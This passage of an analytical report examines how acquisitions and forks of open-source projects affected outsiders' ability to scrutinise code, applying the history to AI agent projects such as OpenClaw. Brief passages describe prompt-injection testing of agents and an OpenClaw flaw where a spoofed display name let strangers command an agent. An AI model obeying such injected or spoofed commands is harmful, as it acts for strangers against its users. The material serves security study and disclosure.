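This division is more useful than the average for judging agent deals. Cursor's purchase of Continue, which ended in a read-only repository, looks like extraction. Earendil has reason to protect pi because it is building its business on it. OpenAI's deal with Steinberger has features of both, because the company brought him into its own work and also promised to support the project he left to a foundation. But a buyer's motive is easier to identify after a deal than before it, and these are associations, since a project already losing momentum may attract buyers who mainly want its engineers.

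News of a takeover can change participation by itself. *Cool or monster?* (Johri, Nov and Mitra, 2011) examines how company takeovers affect open-source communities. Mitra's 2011 thesis, *Collaborative learning in Open Source Software (OSS) communities*, studies the same subject in the newcomers' forums of Java and MySQL, which had both passed to new owners, most recently Oracle. The thesis compares participation around important outside events and finds significant changes, especially among newcomers, even where experts were as active and gave as much help as before. So newcomers seem to react to what they hear about a project's future as well as to how the project treats them. Newcomers asking for help in a forum aren't auditors, but some later become contributors who know a codebase well enough to find its faults.

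### OpenSolaris and the promise of delayed source

Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems, completed in January 2010, included several open-source projects. One was OpenSolaris, the open version of Sun's Solaris operating system. Sun had published the code as its engineers wrote it, with updates every night.

On 13 August 2010 a member of the OpenSolaris community posted an internal Oracle memo that ended this arrangement. Cuddletech's *OpenSolaris R.I.P* (2010) goes through it passage by passage. Oracle would leave the open-source licence on existing files but publish updated code only after each full commercial release. It would stop posting advance descriptions of every design decision and would release no further builds of OpenSolaris. The Register (2010) called this a reversal, since Sun had developed the open version well ahead of the commercial one.

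Under these terms, outsiders could still have read the code of every release eventually. They would have lost the chance to watch engineers fix bugs, which Cuddletech called the biggest downside, and to criticise a design before it shipped. If an outsider found a flaw in the published code, Oracle might have fixed it months earlier or since made it worse. Engineers at Oracle's technology partners, such as Intel, were not outsiders in this sense, and they were to keep full access to the source.

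Oracle disclosed less than the memo had promised. Source code updates stopped on 18 August 2010 without any public announcement, according to slides published by USENIX, an association for computer systems researchers. The slides are about illumos, the community's continuation of the code. Oracle released Solaris 11 in November 2011 but did not release the source for its kernel, the core of the system. The slides, which take the side of illumos, call the promise a lie. Oracle does publish some Solaris source, including for that November release. *Solaris source code downloads* lists components that carry open-source licences. But outsiders could no longer read versions of the kernel newer than the August 2010 code.

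The case bears directly on Earendil's plans for pi, because Zechner has said that some of its commercial features will become fully open after a delay. If an owner keeps such a promise, scrutiny is only postponed, though outsiders have no recent code to examine in the meantime. If the owner changes its mind, they can continue only from the last public version. A licence that converts automatically on a fixed date is therefore safer than a policy memo.

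OpenSolaris was already struggling as a community before Oracle ended it. Cuddletech, a participant who regretted its loss, called its governance a failure from start to finish and rated it lukewarm at best as an open-source project. He valued the access to Sun's engineers more. Losing that access also reduced outside scrutiny, though a count of outside contributions would hardly have shown it.

### MySQL and the missing tests

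The MySQL database, which Oracle also acquired with Sun, stayed open source, but Oracle withdrew the material that let outsiders understand and check its fixes.

MySQL's developers had a rule that each bug fix should come with a test, a short script that reproduced the bug, so they could check that the fix worked and see if the bug came back in later versions. MariaDB's *Disappearing test cases* reported in August 2012 that version 5.5.27 contained the usual number of bug fixes but no new tests. Oracle, which owned MySQL, had changed the testing program to look in an additional folder marked "internal" and left that folder out of the public code. MariaDB is a rival project built from MySQL's code, so it had an interest in the complaint, but anyone who downloaded the release could check that the tests were missing.

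Companies that modified MySQL for their own use, including Facebook, Twitter and Taobao, had relied on these tests. So had the makers of Linux distributions, who often add fixes to older versions and need to check that they work there. The public record of changes, which showed who had altered each line and why, also stopped updating for a while that summer. Oracle updated the record after developers protested but kept the tests private, according to openlife.cc's *Simon Phipps explains the truth behind the missing test cases* (2012). *Conflict in the Commons*, a study of the Sun purchase, argues more generally that open-source developers have been able to counter such corporate moves through collective pressure, though in this case the pressure only partly succeeded.

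Security fixes had become harder to follow before the tests disappeared. Alexander (2012) and others noted on a public security mailing list that Oracle's quarterly security notice for January 2012 listed 27 MySQL vulnerabilities with little other information. A reader could learn how severe Oracle considered a vulnerability and which release contained the fix, but usually not which code change fixed it.

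Tomas Hoger, on the security team at Red Hat, which distributed MySQL to its own customers, spent part of that year trying to work out which change belonged to which CVE number. He first asked Oracle's security team for confirmation on 18 June, and on 27 June he wrote that he had been hoping for comments from Oracle. On 3 August he repeated the request in Hoger (2012), *Re*, a message to the same mailing list that set out his best guesses and asked the team to confirm or correct them. One crash appeared in his guesses under two CVE numbers. For another fix named in the release notes, he recorded in Red Hat's *mysql* (2012), an entry in the company's bug tracker, that he could find no code change that mentioned it.

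So outsiders had the code before and after each fix, but could no longer easily answer these questions:

- Which change repaired a given vulnerability?
- Does the repair work?
- Does a modified or older copy of MySQL still have the flaw?
- Has a later release brought the flaw back?

Oracle had a serious reason for secrecy, because a test that reproduces a security bug also shows how to attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Oracle had learned this in March 2012, when it fixed a bug that let someone crash a MySQL server. Sonatype's *Oracle accidentally release MySQL DoS proof of concept* (2012) reports that Oracle kept the bug reports private but shipped the test with the new version, accidentally publishing a working attack. Tomas Ulin, who ran MySQL engineering at Oracle, told ZDNet that users update very rarely because they don't want to disturb systems that work. In ZDNet's *Oracle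 rebuffs MySQL security update* (2013), he said that the quarterly notices gave customers the severity scores they needed to decide whether to update, and that protecting customers came before publishing exploits.

*My take on privatized MySQL security bugs* (2012) is by a developer who found and reported a way to crash the MySQL server. The report then disappeared from public view, though he could still see it. He thought Oracle's policy was reasonable on the whole. Red Hat also kept some security bugs private for a time, and he wasn't sure that the two companies differed much. But he pointed out that when a serious bug is kept secret, a user who knows about it has no way to defend against it, and independent forks can't help fix it.

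The security argument applies to only part of what Oracle did. Oracle also withheld tests for ordinary bugs and tests that outsiders had already read in public bug reports. An anonymous source told Simon Phipps, formerly responsible for open source at Sun, that Oracle's security team had ordered the change and that company policy forbade anyone to explain it in public. A post on openlife.cc called the ban on explaining the change more absurd than the change itself. Sergei Golubchik, who worked for MariaDB and had handled MySQL's security mailbox for about ten years, replied there that attackers could still build exploits by studying the changes to the source code.

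Disclosures in December 2012 gave some idea of the effect of the missing tests. Someone posted six supposed MySQL vulnerabilities to a public mailing list, each with a working attack. Golubchik reviewed them in MariaDB Foundation's *Unbreakable MySQL?* and found that one was a configuration issue and another affected only outdated versions. Oracle's MySQL 5.5.29 left two of the remaining flaws unfixed and only partly fixed the most dangerous one. The next release didn't correct any of this.

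Outside scrutiny worked in that case, since a rival's engineer found a bad fix and told the public. But the person who discovered the flaw had published attacks that anyone could run against the new release in place of the missing tests. When Oracle found and fixed a flaw itself, outsiders had to find the code change and write their own attack from it. Golubchik wrote that matching notices to changes took hours. Oracle later told him that Linux distributions had no access to the tests and that it did not plan to give them any. In the earlier formula, withholding the tests lowered the chance that an outsider would detect a failed repair, even though all of the program's code stayed open.

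### Downloads, exact source and ready-built releases

Apple bought FoundationDB, a database company, in March 2015. Before the news was public, FoundationDB had removed its software from its website and told users that support would end, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Apple's FoundationDB Deal Sends Waves of Concern Across Open Source World* (2015). Only some of the software around the database had been open source, although the article and many developers at the time called the product itself "formerly open source". The database's core was closed, and outsiders had never had its source code. But they had been able to obtain and test current copies, and losing that ability left them with no way to see how later versions behaved.

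In April 2018, three years after buying FoundationDB, Apple published the database's core under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone could then read, run and change software that had been closed even before the purchase. Someone judging the deal in 2016 would have considered it a loss for scrutiny, but by 2019 it would have counted as a gain after a three-year gap. That gap is tolerable for a database, whose design may stay in use for a decade, but an agent's code would be mainly of historical interest by then.

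IBM's purchase of Red Hat, completed in 2019 for about $34 billion, had a slower effect, if any. For years, Red Hat had published the source code of each released version of its operating system, Red Hat Enterprise Linux. In June 2023 it announced that it would publish only the source of CentOS Stream, the development branch that leads to the next minor version. Customers could still get the exact source of the version they ran.

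Before the change, a researcher without a subscription could check whether a particular release fixed a newly reported flaw by downloading that release's source. Afterwards, the researcher could only infer the answer from CentOS Stream, which contains nearly the same code. Most flaws in the code would remain visible, but outsiders could no longer use public sources to confirm that the code Red Hat published exactly matched what its customers were running. Anyone with a subscription, including the free kind for developers, could still check, but Red Hat's terms let it close the accounts of subscribers who redistribute the source, which limits what they can publish more than what flaws they can find.

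It's hard to say how much of this IBM caused. Four years passed between the purchase and the change, and Red Hat complained about competitors who rebuilt its product from the public source and contributed nothing. It would have faced the same competitors if it had stayed independent. Still, Eller College of Management uses IBM and Red Hat as its example of the kind of deal that Chen and colleagues studied, and the example shows how disclosure can fall even if participation rises. Outsiders could keep contributing to Red Hat's projects in growing numbers while losing public access to the exact source of its main product.

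Similar restrictions have followed more recent deals. *Power Dynamics Rug Pulls Other Impact on Sustainability* (geekygirldawn, 2026) collects cases of what developers call a rug pull, in which a company restricts software that had been free. After Broadcom bought VMware, which owned Bitnami, Bitnami's ready-to-run packages of open-source programs went behind a paywall. After the software company Perforce bought the configuration tool Puppet, it made development and releases private, and part of the community left to continue the code as OpenVox. Outsiders who wanted to test exactly what paying customers installed then had to pay, accept the owner's terms, or build something similar that might not match.

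The same collection includes a case with no acquisition. Buoyant, which sponsors the networking tool Linkerd, put the stable, ready-built releases behind a paywall and kept the rest of the project open. Original owners restrict their software too, usually because they need revenue. Some of the projects that became less open after a purchase would probably have done so without one, but a list of bad cases can't show how many.

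### Purchases that gave outsiders more

Other acquisitions gave outsiders more ways to examine code. GitHub, which Microsoft had bought in 2018, acquired the code-analysis company Semmle in September 2019. Semmle's tool, CodeQL, turns a program into a database that researchers can search. A researcher who finds a program that passes untrusted input straight to the command line can write a query for that mistake and run it on thousands of other programs. Semmle had already offered free analysis of open-source projects. Two months after the acquisition, GitHub made CodeQL itself free for research and for use on open-source code, and started a security lab that published its findings and queries.

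This deal increased outside scrutiny of many projects unconnected to either company. However, the engine that runs the queries remained closed, and anyone who wanted to analyse private code in bulk needed a commercial licence. GitHub also had an unusual incentive, since its business is hosting other people's code and it benefits when that code is safer. A company that buys a tool for examining its own products does not have the same incentive.

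Red Hat provides another example, from before it had a parent company. In 2015, Data Center Knowledge described it as a frequent buyer that had shown it could succeed without making technology proprietary. Later that year, Red Hat bought Ansible, whose automation tool was open source but whose control panel, Tower, was closed. In 2017, Red Hat released Tower's underlying code as an open-source project called AWX. Outsiders could then examine code that handled passwords and permissions for large numbers of machines.

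These examples fit the finding about buyers with open-source experience, but they also show that such experience doesn't guarantee openness. Red Hat opened Tower in 2017 but narrowed public access to its main product in 2023. A buyer tends to open what helps its business and close what competitors resell.

### How well the history applies to agents

None of the counts measures scrutiny directly. A researcher who spends a month attacking the program and reports one serious flaw by private email may not be counted at all, while a contributor who adds a new colour scheme is. Contributions and scrutiny are probably connected, because people who work on code notice things in it. But in the MySQL case, Oracle could have received more outside contributions in 2012 than the year before and still have left outsiders unable to check its fixes.

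Cases such as OpenSolaris and MySQL show that a buyer can reduce scrutiny, and how, but not how often buyers do so. They are famous because developers were angry about them, while purchases after which outsiders kept submitting tests draw little attention. The counts are less prone to this selection bias but not free of it, because companies tend to buy projects that are already growing. A comparison group corrects for that only if its projects would have followed the same path as the acquired ones had there been no purchase. A purchase also brings publicity, which may draw in outsiders for a while whatever the new owner does.

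Given both weaknesses, a weaker version of the premise still holds. On average, acquisitions seem to attract outside contributors rather than drive them away. The more consistent loss is among the project's own staff. Whether outsiders lose access depends on the buyer, and the loss is often less noticeable than closed code. It may be a delay, a missing test or a public version that doesn't exactly match the one people use. Outsiders who look only at the licence would miss all of these.

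The comparison with agents is even weaker for behaviour. A database given the same data and the same command usually does the same thing, so a skilled outsider can rebuild a missing test from the code change. This often fails with an agent. If a developer responds to a prompt injection by adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions, nobody can tell from reading the warning whether the attack still works. Someone has to run the attack many times, in different wordings, as Zhang and colleagues did with OpenClaw's skills. A company that left an agent's code public but kept its collection of attacks private would be repeating Oracle's policy in a setting where more of the information is in the tests.

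In 2012, matching 27 terse notices to changes in the code took experts like Hoger and Golubchik. A current AI model could do much of that work quickly, which helps outsiders when a project's owner withholds details. It also weakens the case for withholding them, since attackers can use the same models. But it doesn't help outsiders who have no current code to give the model, such as those who wanted to examine Solaris 11.

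In most of these cases, people also kept running the software on their own machines, where they could see what it did. For agents, the more likely change is that users move to a version on the company's servers, where the logs would also be kept. The closest precedent is FoundationDB between 2015 and 2018, because outsiders lost access to the program itself. But Apple had taken the database for its own use, and few outsiders depended on how it behaved. A hosted agent would still be reading users' email and spending their money after they could no longer inspect it.

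## What a fork can and cannot preserve

Many open-source developers would call these losses temporary, because anyone can fork the last open version if a new owner closes the code or withholds the tests. *Sustainability of Open Source software communities beyond a fork* (Gamalielsson and Lundell, 2013) quotes an argument by Nyman and colleagues that forking helps projects survive "extreme events such as commercial acquisitions". If that is right, a fork could replace whatever scrutiny the owner took away, and the third premise fails for Continue, pi, OpenClaw and any other agent project with a permissive licence.

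On GitHub, a "fork" usually means a personal copy that someone makes to propose a change. A hard fork is a separate project with its own name, developers and governance, and only a hard fork can take over from the original. Microsoft knows of thousands of forks of AutoGen, its framework for building agents, but many are copies for personal use or for start-ups building on the code.

Lasting hard forks are uncommon. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) counted about 18 projects whose owners had moved them from open to non-open licences since 2018. It found lasting hard forks of only five, all relicensed by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. MongoDB's licence change in 2018 started the trend and produced no fork.

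### What a working fork needs

Anyone forking a project needs a version they may legally copy. An owner can restrict later versions, but it can't take back an open licence on code it has already released. Amazon built OpenSearch, its fork of the search engine Elasticsearch, from version 7.10.2, which still had an open licence. If a licence lets outsiders read code but not freely use it, building a community around a fork is hard, according to Dirk Riehle, who researches open-source businesses. Earendil plans to release some of pi's commercial features under such a licence, so a fork of pi would probably have to do without them until they became fully open.

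A fork also needs maintainers who understand the code. Five Amazon employees had contributed to Elasticsearch in the year before its licence changed, and one of them had worked at Elastic until November 2020, so Amazon's fork, OpenSearch, started with some inside knowledge. Nobody who worked on OpenTofu, the fork of HashiCorp's infrastructure tool Terraform, had contributed to Terraform before. OpenTofu survived anyway, so newcomers can evidently learn a large codebase if they have enough time and money. A hiring deal leaves the licence unchanged but makes it harder for a fork to find maintainers who know the code.

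A licence to the code normally doesn't include the right to use the project's name. Earendil owns the trademark on pi, so an independent fork would need a different name, and its developers would have to persuade users that it was much the same software. Developers also install packages from a registry by name, so whoever controls the name there decides what code they get.

A fork needs funding. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto against Terraform's new licence, but 31 people at 11 organisations did most of the work on its fork, OpenTofu, in the first year. Employees of one company, Spacelift, made over half of the changes. The original owner may have more to spend than the fork, partly because of the restrictions that people objected to. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) reports that Buoyant put Linkerd's ready-built releases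 behind a paywall in February 2024, and announced that October that it had doubled its recurring revenue and was using some of the money to hire more maintainers.

Users also have to be able to switch to the fork. Voss argues on a personal blog that OpenTofu and Valkey, the fork of the database Redis, worked because they kept the same connections to other software. Valkey's users could keep their programs and data files, and OpenTofu's users could keep their plug-ins and records of what they had set up. Agent users can move their skills and memory files just as easily if these are on their own machines. If the files are on a company's servers, users can take only what the company lets them export.

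The last requirement, which is easy to forget, is a private channel where researchers can report vulnerabilities to the maintainers before telling everyone else. A fork's maintainers have to publish a contact address, choose people they trust to read the reports, and persuade other projects' maintainers to warn them about flaws in shared code. At first, many researchers will keep writing to the original owner, who may not pass their reports on. The developer who found a way to crash MySQL complained that forks can't help fix a bug the owner keeps secret.

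### Who worked on the originals and the forks

Foster works with CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities. She compared three original projects with their forks by counting the people who made at least ten commits (saved changes to the code) to Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five to the others. The figures for Valkey's full first year come from *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026).

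| Original and fork | Original, year before relicensing | Original, after relicensing | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch | 67 Elastic employees, 3 outsiders | 65 employees, 2 outsiders (one year) | 7 Amazon employees and 2 others in the first year; 40 and 6 in 2023–24 |
| Terraform, OpenTofu | 21 HashiCorp employees, 2 outsiders | 24 employees, 2 outsiders (one year) | 31 people at 11 organisations in the first year |
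| Redis, Valkey | 6 Redis employees, 12 outsiders | 7 employees, no outsiders (six months) | 29 people at 10 companies in six months; 52 at 13 companies in the first year |

Terraform had almost no regular outside contributors before HashiCorp relicensed it. CHAOSS's *What Happens to Relicensed Open Source Projects and Their Forks?* (2025) concludes that the relicensing probably affected only Terraform's users. Afterwards, far more people outside HashiCorp knew the code well, although they knew the version in OpenTofu, the fork. Amazon's fork, OpenSearch, brought less change because one company's employees still did most of the work. Amazon transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in September 2024.

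Before Redis changed its licence, employees of other companies had made almost twice as many commits as its own staff. All of the regular outside contributors stopped contributing after the change. Of the 52 people who worked on the fork, Valkey, in its first year, 22 had contributed to Redis before. The fork preserved their knowledge but left Redis, which many people still used, without regular outside contributors. An assessment of how much a successful fork adds to scrutiny should subtract this loss.

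Redis may be unusual. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) found no mass departure of the most active outsiders from Terraform, MongoDB and two other relicensed projects. Activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, and the paper suggests that relicensing may stall a community's growth.

Counts of regular contributors also omit people who find one flaw, submit one fix and never return. Foster's percentages imply that people below her minimum for regular contributors made roughly 200 commits to Terraform in the year before relicensing and 140 in the year after. They made roughly 100 commits to Redis in the year before its relicensing and 50 in the six months after, so the rate hardly changed. This is only weak evidence that occasional outsiders kept contributing, because some of these people were probably employees.

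None of these three disputes followed an acquisition. In each case, the vendor that already owned the project changed its licence, and HashiCorp did so before IBM agreed to buy the company. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026), which analyses all three communities, describes how vendors justified the new licences by accusing others of freeriding. Elastic and Redis complained that large cloud companies were making money from their work. The new licences threatened that income, so those companies had a reason to support a fork and the money to do it.

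A deal for an agent project may not create any such sponsor. If a buyer hires the maintainers, leaves the licence alone and gradually moves users to its own servers, no large company loses a business. The people who lose something are researchers and individual users, who are unlikely to pay a team of engineers for years. (AI coding tools have probably made a fork cheaper to maintain than it was in 2021 or 2023, but someone still has to check the changes and answer reports.)

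Forks may also influence the owner. Elastic removed Elasticsearch's open licence and added a new one three and a half years later, in August 2024. Redis did the same in May 2025, little more than a year after removing its own. Competition from the forks is a plausible reason, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Forks that followed an acquisition

LibreOffice is better evidence on acquisitions because developers forked it from the office software OpenOffice.org eight months after Oracle bought Sun, OpenOffice.org's owner. They set up their own foundation, and companies including Red Hat, Novell and Canonical supported the work. Gamalielsson and Lundell examined the record of code changes (commits) up to May 2013, 33 months after the split, and found no sign of decline. LibreOffice had roughly 100 to 150 active committers throughout, compared with around 50 for OpenOffice.org in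 its later years under Sun.

LibreOffice also kept much of OpenOffice.org's expertise. The 67 people who had worked on both projects, but not on OpenOffice.org's official successor, Apache OpenOffice, made 92% of all commits to OpenOffice.org and 56% of those to LibreOffice. However, only 0.4% of the commits by the six most active of these people went to LibreOffice, and the most active of all made 89,931 commits to OpenOffice.org and two to LibreOffice. LibreOffice replaced them mainly by recruiting about 20 new committers a month, and more than half of its committers made five commits or fewer.

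Oracle gave OpenOffice.org to the Apache Software Foundation in June 2011, and the project continued there as Apache OpenOffice. Its number of active committers halved in its second year. The move to a respected foundation didn't secure enough people to work on the code, and the same could happen when a buyer offers a foundation as a safeguard.

Similarly, Michael Widenius, one of MySQL's founders, started MariaDB in 2009, the year Oracle agreed to buy Sun. Foster notes that successful older forks such as LibreOffice and MariaDB were often led by people who had worked on the original. MariaDB's engineers used their knowledge of MySQL when they discovered Oracle's faulty repairs in 2012, so a fork's developers can also scrutinize the original.

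In a more recent case, developers forked Puppet in January 2025 to create OpenVox. Perforce, Puppet's new owner, had kept the open licence but slowed the public release of code, leaving the open version several releases behind the one Perforce distributed under its own terms. Foster and Germonprez explain that users could either accept those terms, and buy support if they ran more than 25 machines, or switch to the fork. (Foster worked at Puppet from 2012 to 2015.) OpenVox again gave outsiders current code to examine, but not the code in Perforce's newer releases.

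These cases show that a fork can survive for years after an acquisition, but not how often this happens, because researchers study the forks that survived. The programs also run on the user's own machine, so a copy of the code was nearly a copy of the whole product, which is seldom true of an agent.

### AutoGen and AG2

The best-documented fork of an agent framework is AG2, which came out of a dispute at Microsoft and did not involve an acquisition. Microsoft and academic partners had developed the original framework, AutoGen, which lets developers build agents that work together by exchanging messages. Chi Wang, one of AutoGen's creators, left Microsoft and continued the code with Qingyun Wu. They copied it in September 2024 and launched the copy as AG2 that November. According to Forward Future's *Agents in Action*, Wang went to Google DeepMind, and Wu is an assistant professor at Penn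 State University.

The two sides disagreed about how much of the team had left. Saplin wrote in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts* that the "original creators" had branched out. Gagan Bansal, a Microsoft researcher and the second author of the AutoGen paper, objected in the comments that only one full-time employee had left. Microsoft's *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* mentions more than 20 staff who had worked on the project full-time or part-time over the previous year.

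Microsoft kept the repository, the AutoGen name and most of the staff. AG2 had the code, which anyone could copy, and two things the licence did not cover: the community's chat server and control of the package names "autogen" and "pyautogen". In *Confusion created by forks* (2024), Microsoft told users that it could no longer administer pyautogen and complained that many of its team members could not take part in discussions on the chat server. It later regained control of that package and pointed it at its own code, according to Microsoft's *pyautogen*.

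A developer who ran the same installation command in late 2024 and again after Microsoft regained control could get software from two rival projects. This inconveniences users and also makes scrutiny harder, because security advisories identify software by package name and version number. Someone who had not followed the dispute could easily read the wrong project's advisories.

Both projects still existed in late 2026, but neither was developing the code they had shared. Microsoft replaced it with a rewrite, AutoGen 0.4, which was not compatible with earlier versions. In a comment on Saplin's article, Marc Sweet, one of the rewrite's architects, denied that AutoGen would pass to community maintenance. In October 2025 Microsoft stopped adding features to AutoGen in favour of a successor, Agent Framework, but promised to continue bug fixes and security patches, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft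 retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Sweet may have been sincere, but by August 2026, less than two years after his comment, the notice in Microsoft's *AutoGen* repository described the project as "community managed going forward".

Pioneer Square Labs records a 2025 investment in AG2 by its venture fund and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, though AG2 still describes its maintainers as volunteers from several organisations. In 2026 AG2 released a redesigned version 1.0 and moved the code it had inherited from AutoGen to a separate repository, AG2 Classic. Classic receives only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*.

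The fork kept a second group of developers working in the open, and outsiders can still read all the code, though there is now much more of it. An outsider who wants to know whether a fault in the 2024 code still matters has to consider Microsoft's old version, its rewrite and its successor framework, as well as AG2 Classic and the new AG2.

### What a fork of an agent does not inherit

An open licence covers the published code. Several things that outsiders need in order to examine an agent are usually somewhere else:

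- The hosted service stays with the owner, along with any private code that runs it. People who go on using it are using software that the fork's developers can't see.
- The owner also keeps the usage logs. These record how the agent has failed in real tasks, so the fork's developers have to discover many of the same failures again.
- Unpublished vulnerability reports stay in the owner's inbox, although the flaws they describe are in the fork's copy as well. The same goes for private tests and collections of attacks.
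- Repairs that the owner makes after the split don't reach the fork unless someone transfers them.
- A closed model is available only from the company that runs it. The fork has to pay for access and accept the provider's terms, and the provider may be the company that acquired the original project.

For anyone studying behaviour, the most serious gap in a fork is the model. The fork's developers could switch to a model with published weights, which nobody can withdraw. But the earlier tests of OpenClaw with different models suggest that they would then be examining a different agent.

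### How a repaired flaw survives in the other branch

When a project forks, both versions contain the same flaws. Suppose a researcher later reports one of them to the original project's owner, who fixes it and publishes the new code. The fork's maintainers have to notice the change, recognise that it fixes a vulnerability, and check whether their version has the same flaw. If it does, they have to adapt, test and release the fix, and tell their users. Until they finish, attackers can use the published fix to work out where to look in the fork.

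This can take a long time because the two groups often don't talk. Foster cites a 2022 study by Businge and colleagues, which found that hard forks usually have little or no contact with the original project. The more each side changes the code, the less likely a fix for one will work in the other.

Licences can make the exchange of fixes between a project and its fork one-sided. Valkey uses a permissive licence, so Redis can copy its fixes. Redis's newer licences have conditions that Valkey's does not, so Valkey's developers can't simply copy Redis's fixes and may have to write their own. Microsoft and AG2 can copy each other's fixes because both use permissive licences.

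A flaw in AG2 shows how one fault can spread between packages. Aikido's *ag2 is vulnerable to Insecure Deserialization* (2026) describes a weakness in how AG2 stored temporary data on disk. Anyone who could place a file in the storage folder could make the program run code of their choice. The flaw was present from an early release, 0.3.2b2, until AG2 fixed it in version 0.12.0. Aikido's *autogen is vulnerable to Insecure Deserialization* (2026) reports that the flaw also affected the "autogen" package, because each release of that package automatically installed the matching release of AG2. AutoGen 0.2, from which AG2 started, used the same storage library, so people still running Microsoft's old version would have to check that version separately.

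Forking sometimes protects users from flaws later added to the original project. In June 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for building agents, that could have let an attacker run code on a developer's machine. According to OffSeq's *Microsoft fixes AutoGen Studio flaw that enabled code execution*, the flaw affected only developers who had built the tool from Microsoft's repository during a short period before release. A fork made before the flaw was introduced would not have contained it unless the fork's developers had copied the new code.

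### Which scrutiny a fork protects

After a takeover, a fork preserves community red-teaming better than other kinds of outside scrutiny. Outsiders can install the fork, attack it and publish what they find, and its maintainers can fix the faults. For a project like Continue, whose owner has frozen the repository, a well-run fork would restore most of what outside researchers lost.

A fork preserves only part of what an independent audit needs, because it doesn't give auditors access to the buyer's servers and records. Public incident reporting depends on where the users are. If most stay with the buyer's hosted agent, most failures will occur there, and the fork will not make them easier to see.

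In every channel, outsiders are examining the fork, and their findings apply to the buyer's agent only while the two remain similar. Soon after a split, a code flaw in the fork is a good reason to try the same attack on the buyer's product, but Microsoft and AG2 had both replaced their shared code within about two years. Behaviour can diverge much sooner, because the buyer can change the model or its instructions at any time. If an agent's outside contributors all leave for the fork, as the regular ones at Redis did, outsiders could see a smaller share of the failures in the buyer's agent even if the fork does well.

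## OpenClaw before and after its creator joined OpenAI

OpenClaw's code stayed open after its creator took a job at OpenAI, so it has not needed a fork to keep it open. The project also publishes security advisories and the code changes that fix the flaws, so outsiders can compare its security record before and after the deal. The baseline is weak, though, because the first advisories appeared only about two weeks before the deal, just as the agent was becoming famous.

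### The deal and the foundation

Peter Steinberger released the agent in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January. On 15 February he joined OpenAI in a hiring deal, and the code kept its MIT licence.

In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, Battelle (2026) doubted that OpenClaw would stay open and repeated his 2024 warning that agents would not work for people if they depended on the business models of large technology companies.

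The promised foundation took about five months to set up. *OpenClaw Foundation*, notes on a 17 April talk, describes it as almost operational but delayed by the US banking system. The founders wanted it partly to counter the story that OpenAI had "bought OpenClaw". It launched in July as a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* names ten full-time staff, six of them engineers. The foundation's stated purpose is to keep the project open, independent and under the MIT licence.

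OpenAI is a major donor, though the University of Michigan has given more. OpenAI also supplies inference (the computing that runs the models) and Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws in code. Steinberger leads Claw Labs, an OpenAI team that works on product improvements shared with OpenClaw. According to the launch post, he "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". So the person with the most say over OpenClaw works for a company that now sells its own personal agents, called Dots.

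An outsider judging the foundation's independence would want to know who appoints its board, who can overrule Steinberger, and who owns the project's name, repository and package name. The launch post doesn't include this information or mention a charter, bylaws or board. But Remote OpenClaw, an unofficial site, describes a charter that prevents any single company from taking control, and says OpenAI has no board seat and no veto over technical decisions. Some press coverage also mentions a charter, along with a technical steering committee and a board whose first outside member is the investor David Morin.

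These accounts may be right, but they can't replace the text of a charter. US law lets anyone check by asking a charity of this type for its application for tax exemption, which includes its founding documents, and its annual returns, which name its directors. The foundation's first return is probably not due until 2027.

Other companies' interest in OpenClaw may protect it better than a charter would. Microsoft has built an agent product called Scout on OpenClaw, and NVIDIA offers a packaged version called NemoClaw. Tencent pays full-time maintainers. Red Hat employs a core maintainer, and Watt (2026) announced its sponsorship in September in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*. If OpenAI tried to steer the project towards its own products, several large companies would have a reason to object and the money to support a fork, a protection that few agent projects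 have.

OpenAI could still withdraw its donations, the inference and Steinberger's working hours. The inference may be hard to replace. Cawley (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, reported in October that Steinberger had used that much in a single month, with OpenAI able to afford it. (Tokens are the units of text in which companies charge for a model's work.)

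### 470 advisories in 75 days

Three researchers at Texas A&M University collected every advisory for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Their paper, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, divides the 470 advisories into three waves.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
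| 1 March to 15 April | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |

The first wave ends one day after the deal, so the table is close to a before-and-after comparison. In the next 58 days, the project published 397 advisories, or 6.8 a day. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger counted 535 published advisories by 30 April. That is 65 more than the Texas study had found two weeks earlier, or again about 4.3 a day.

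The rate of publication nearly tripled after the deal, then returned to its earlier level. If the deal had made the maintainers secretive or driven researchers away, the rate should have fallen soon afterwards.

Several advisories can come from the same mistake, however. OpenClaw's users can list the people who may give the agent orders through a chat service. On Nextcloud Talk, the code accepted a sender if the list contained either their permanent account ID or their display name, which anyone can change. A stranger could take the display name "alice" and give orders to an agent that trusted the real alice. The same mistake accounts for 13 advisories across different chat services, because developers had written each connection separately. With one shared check, the project might have had only one advisory for it.

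The Texas researchers could trace such mistakes because the project had published the fixes and often the tests. An existing test checked that the agent accepted orders from a listed Telegram username, which the developers regarded as a feature. The fix renamed the test and reversed its expected result. Oracle withheld this kind of evidence after it bought MySQL.

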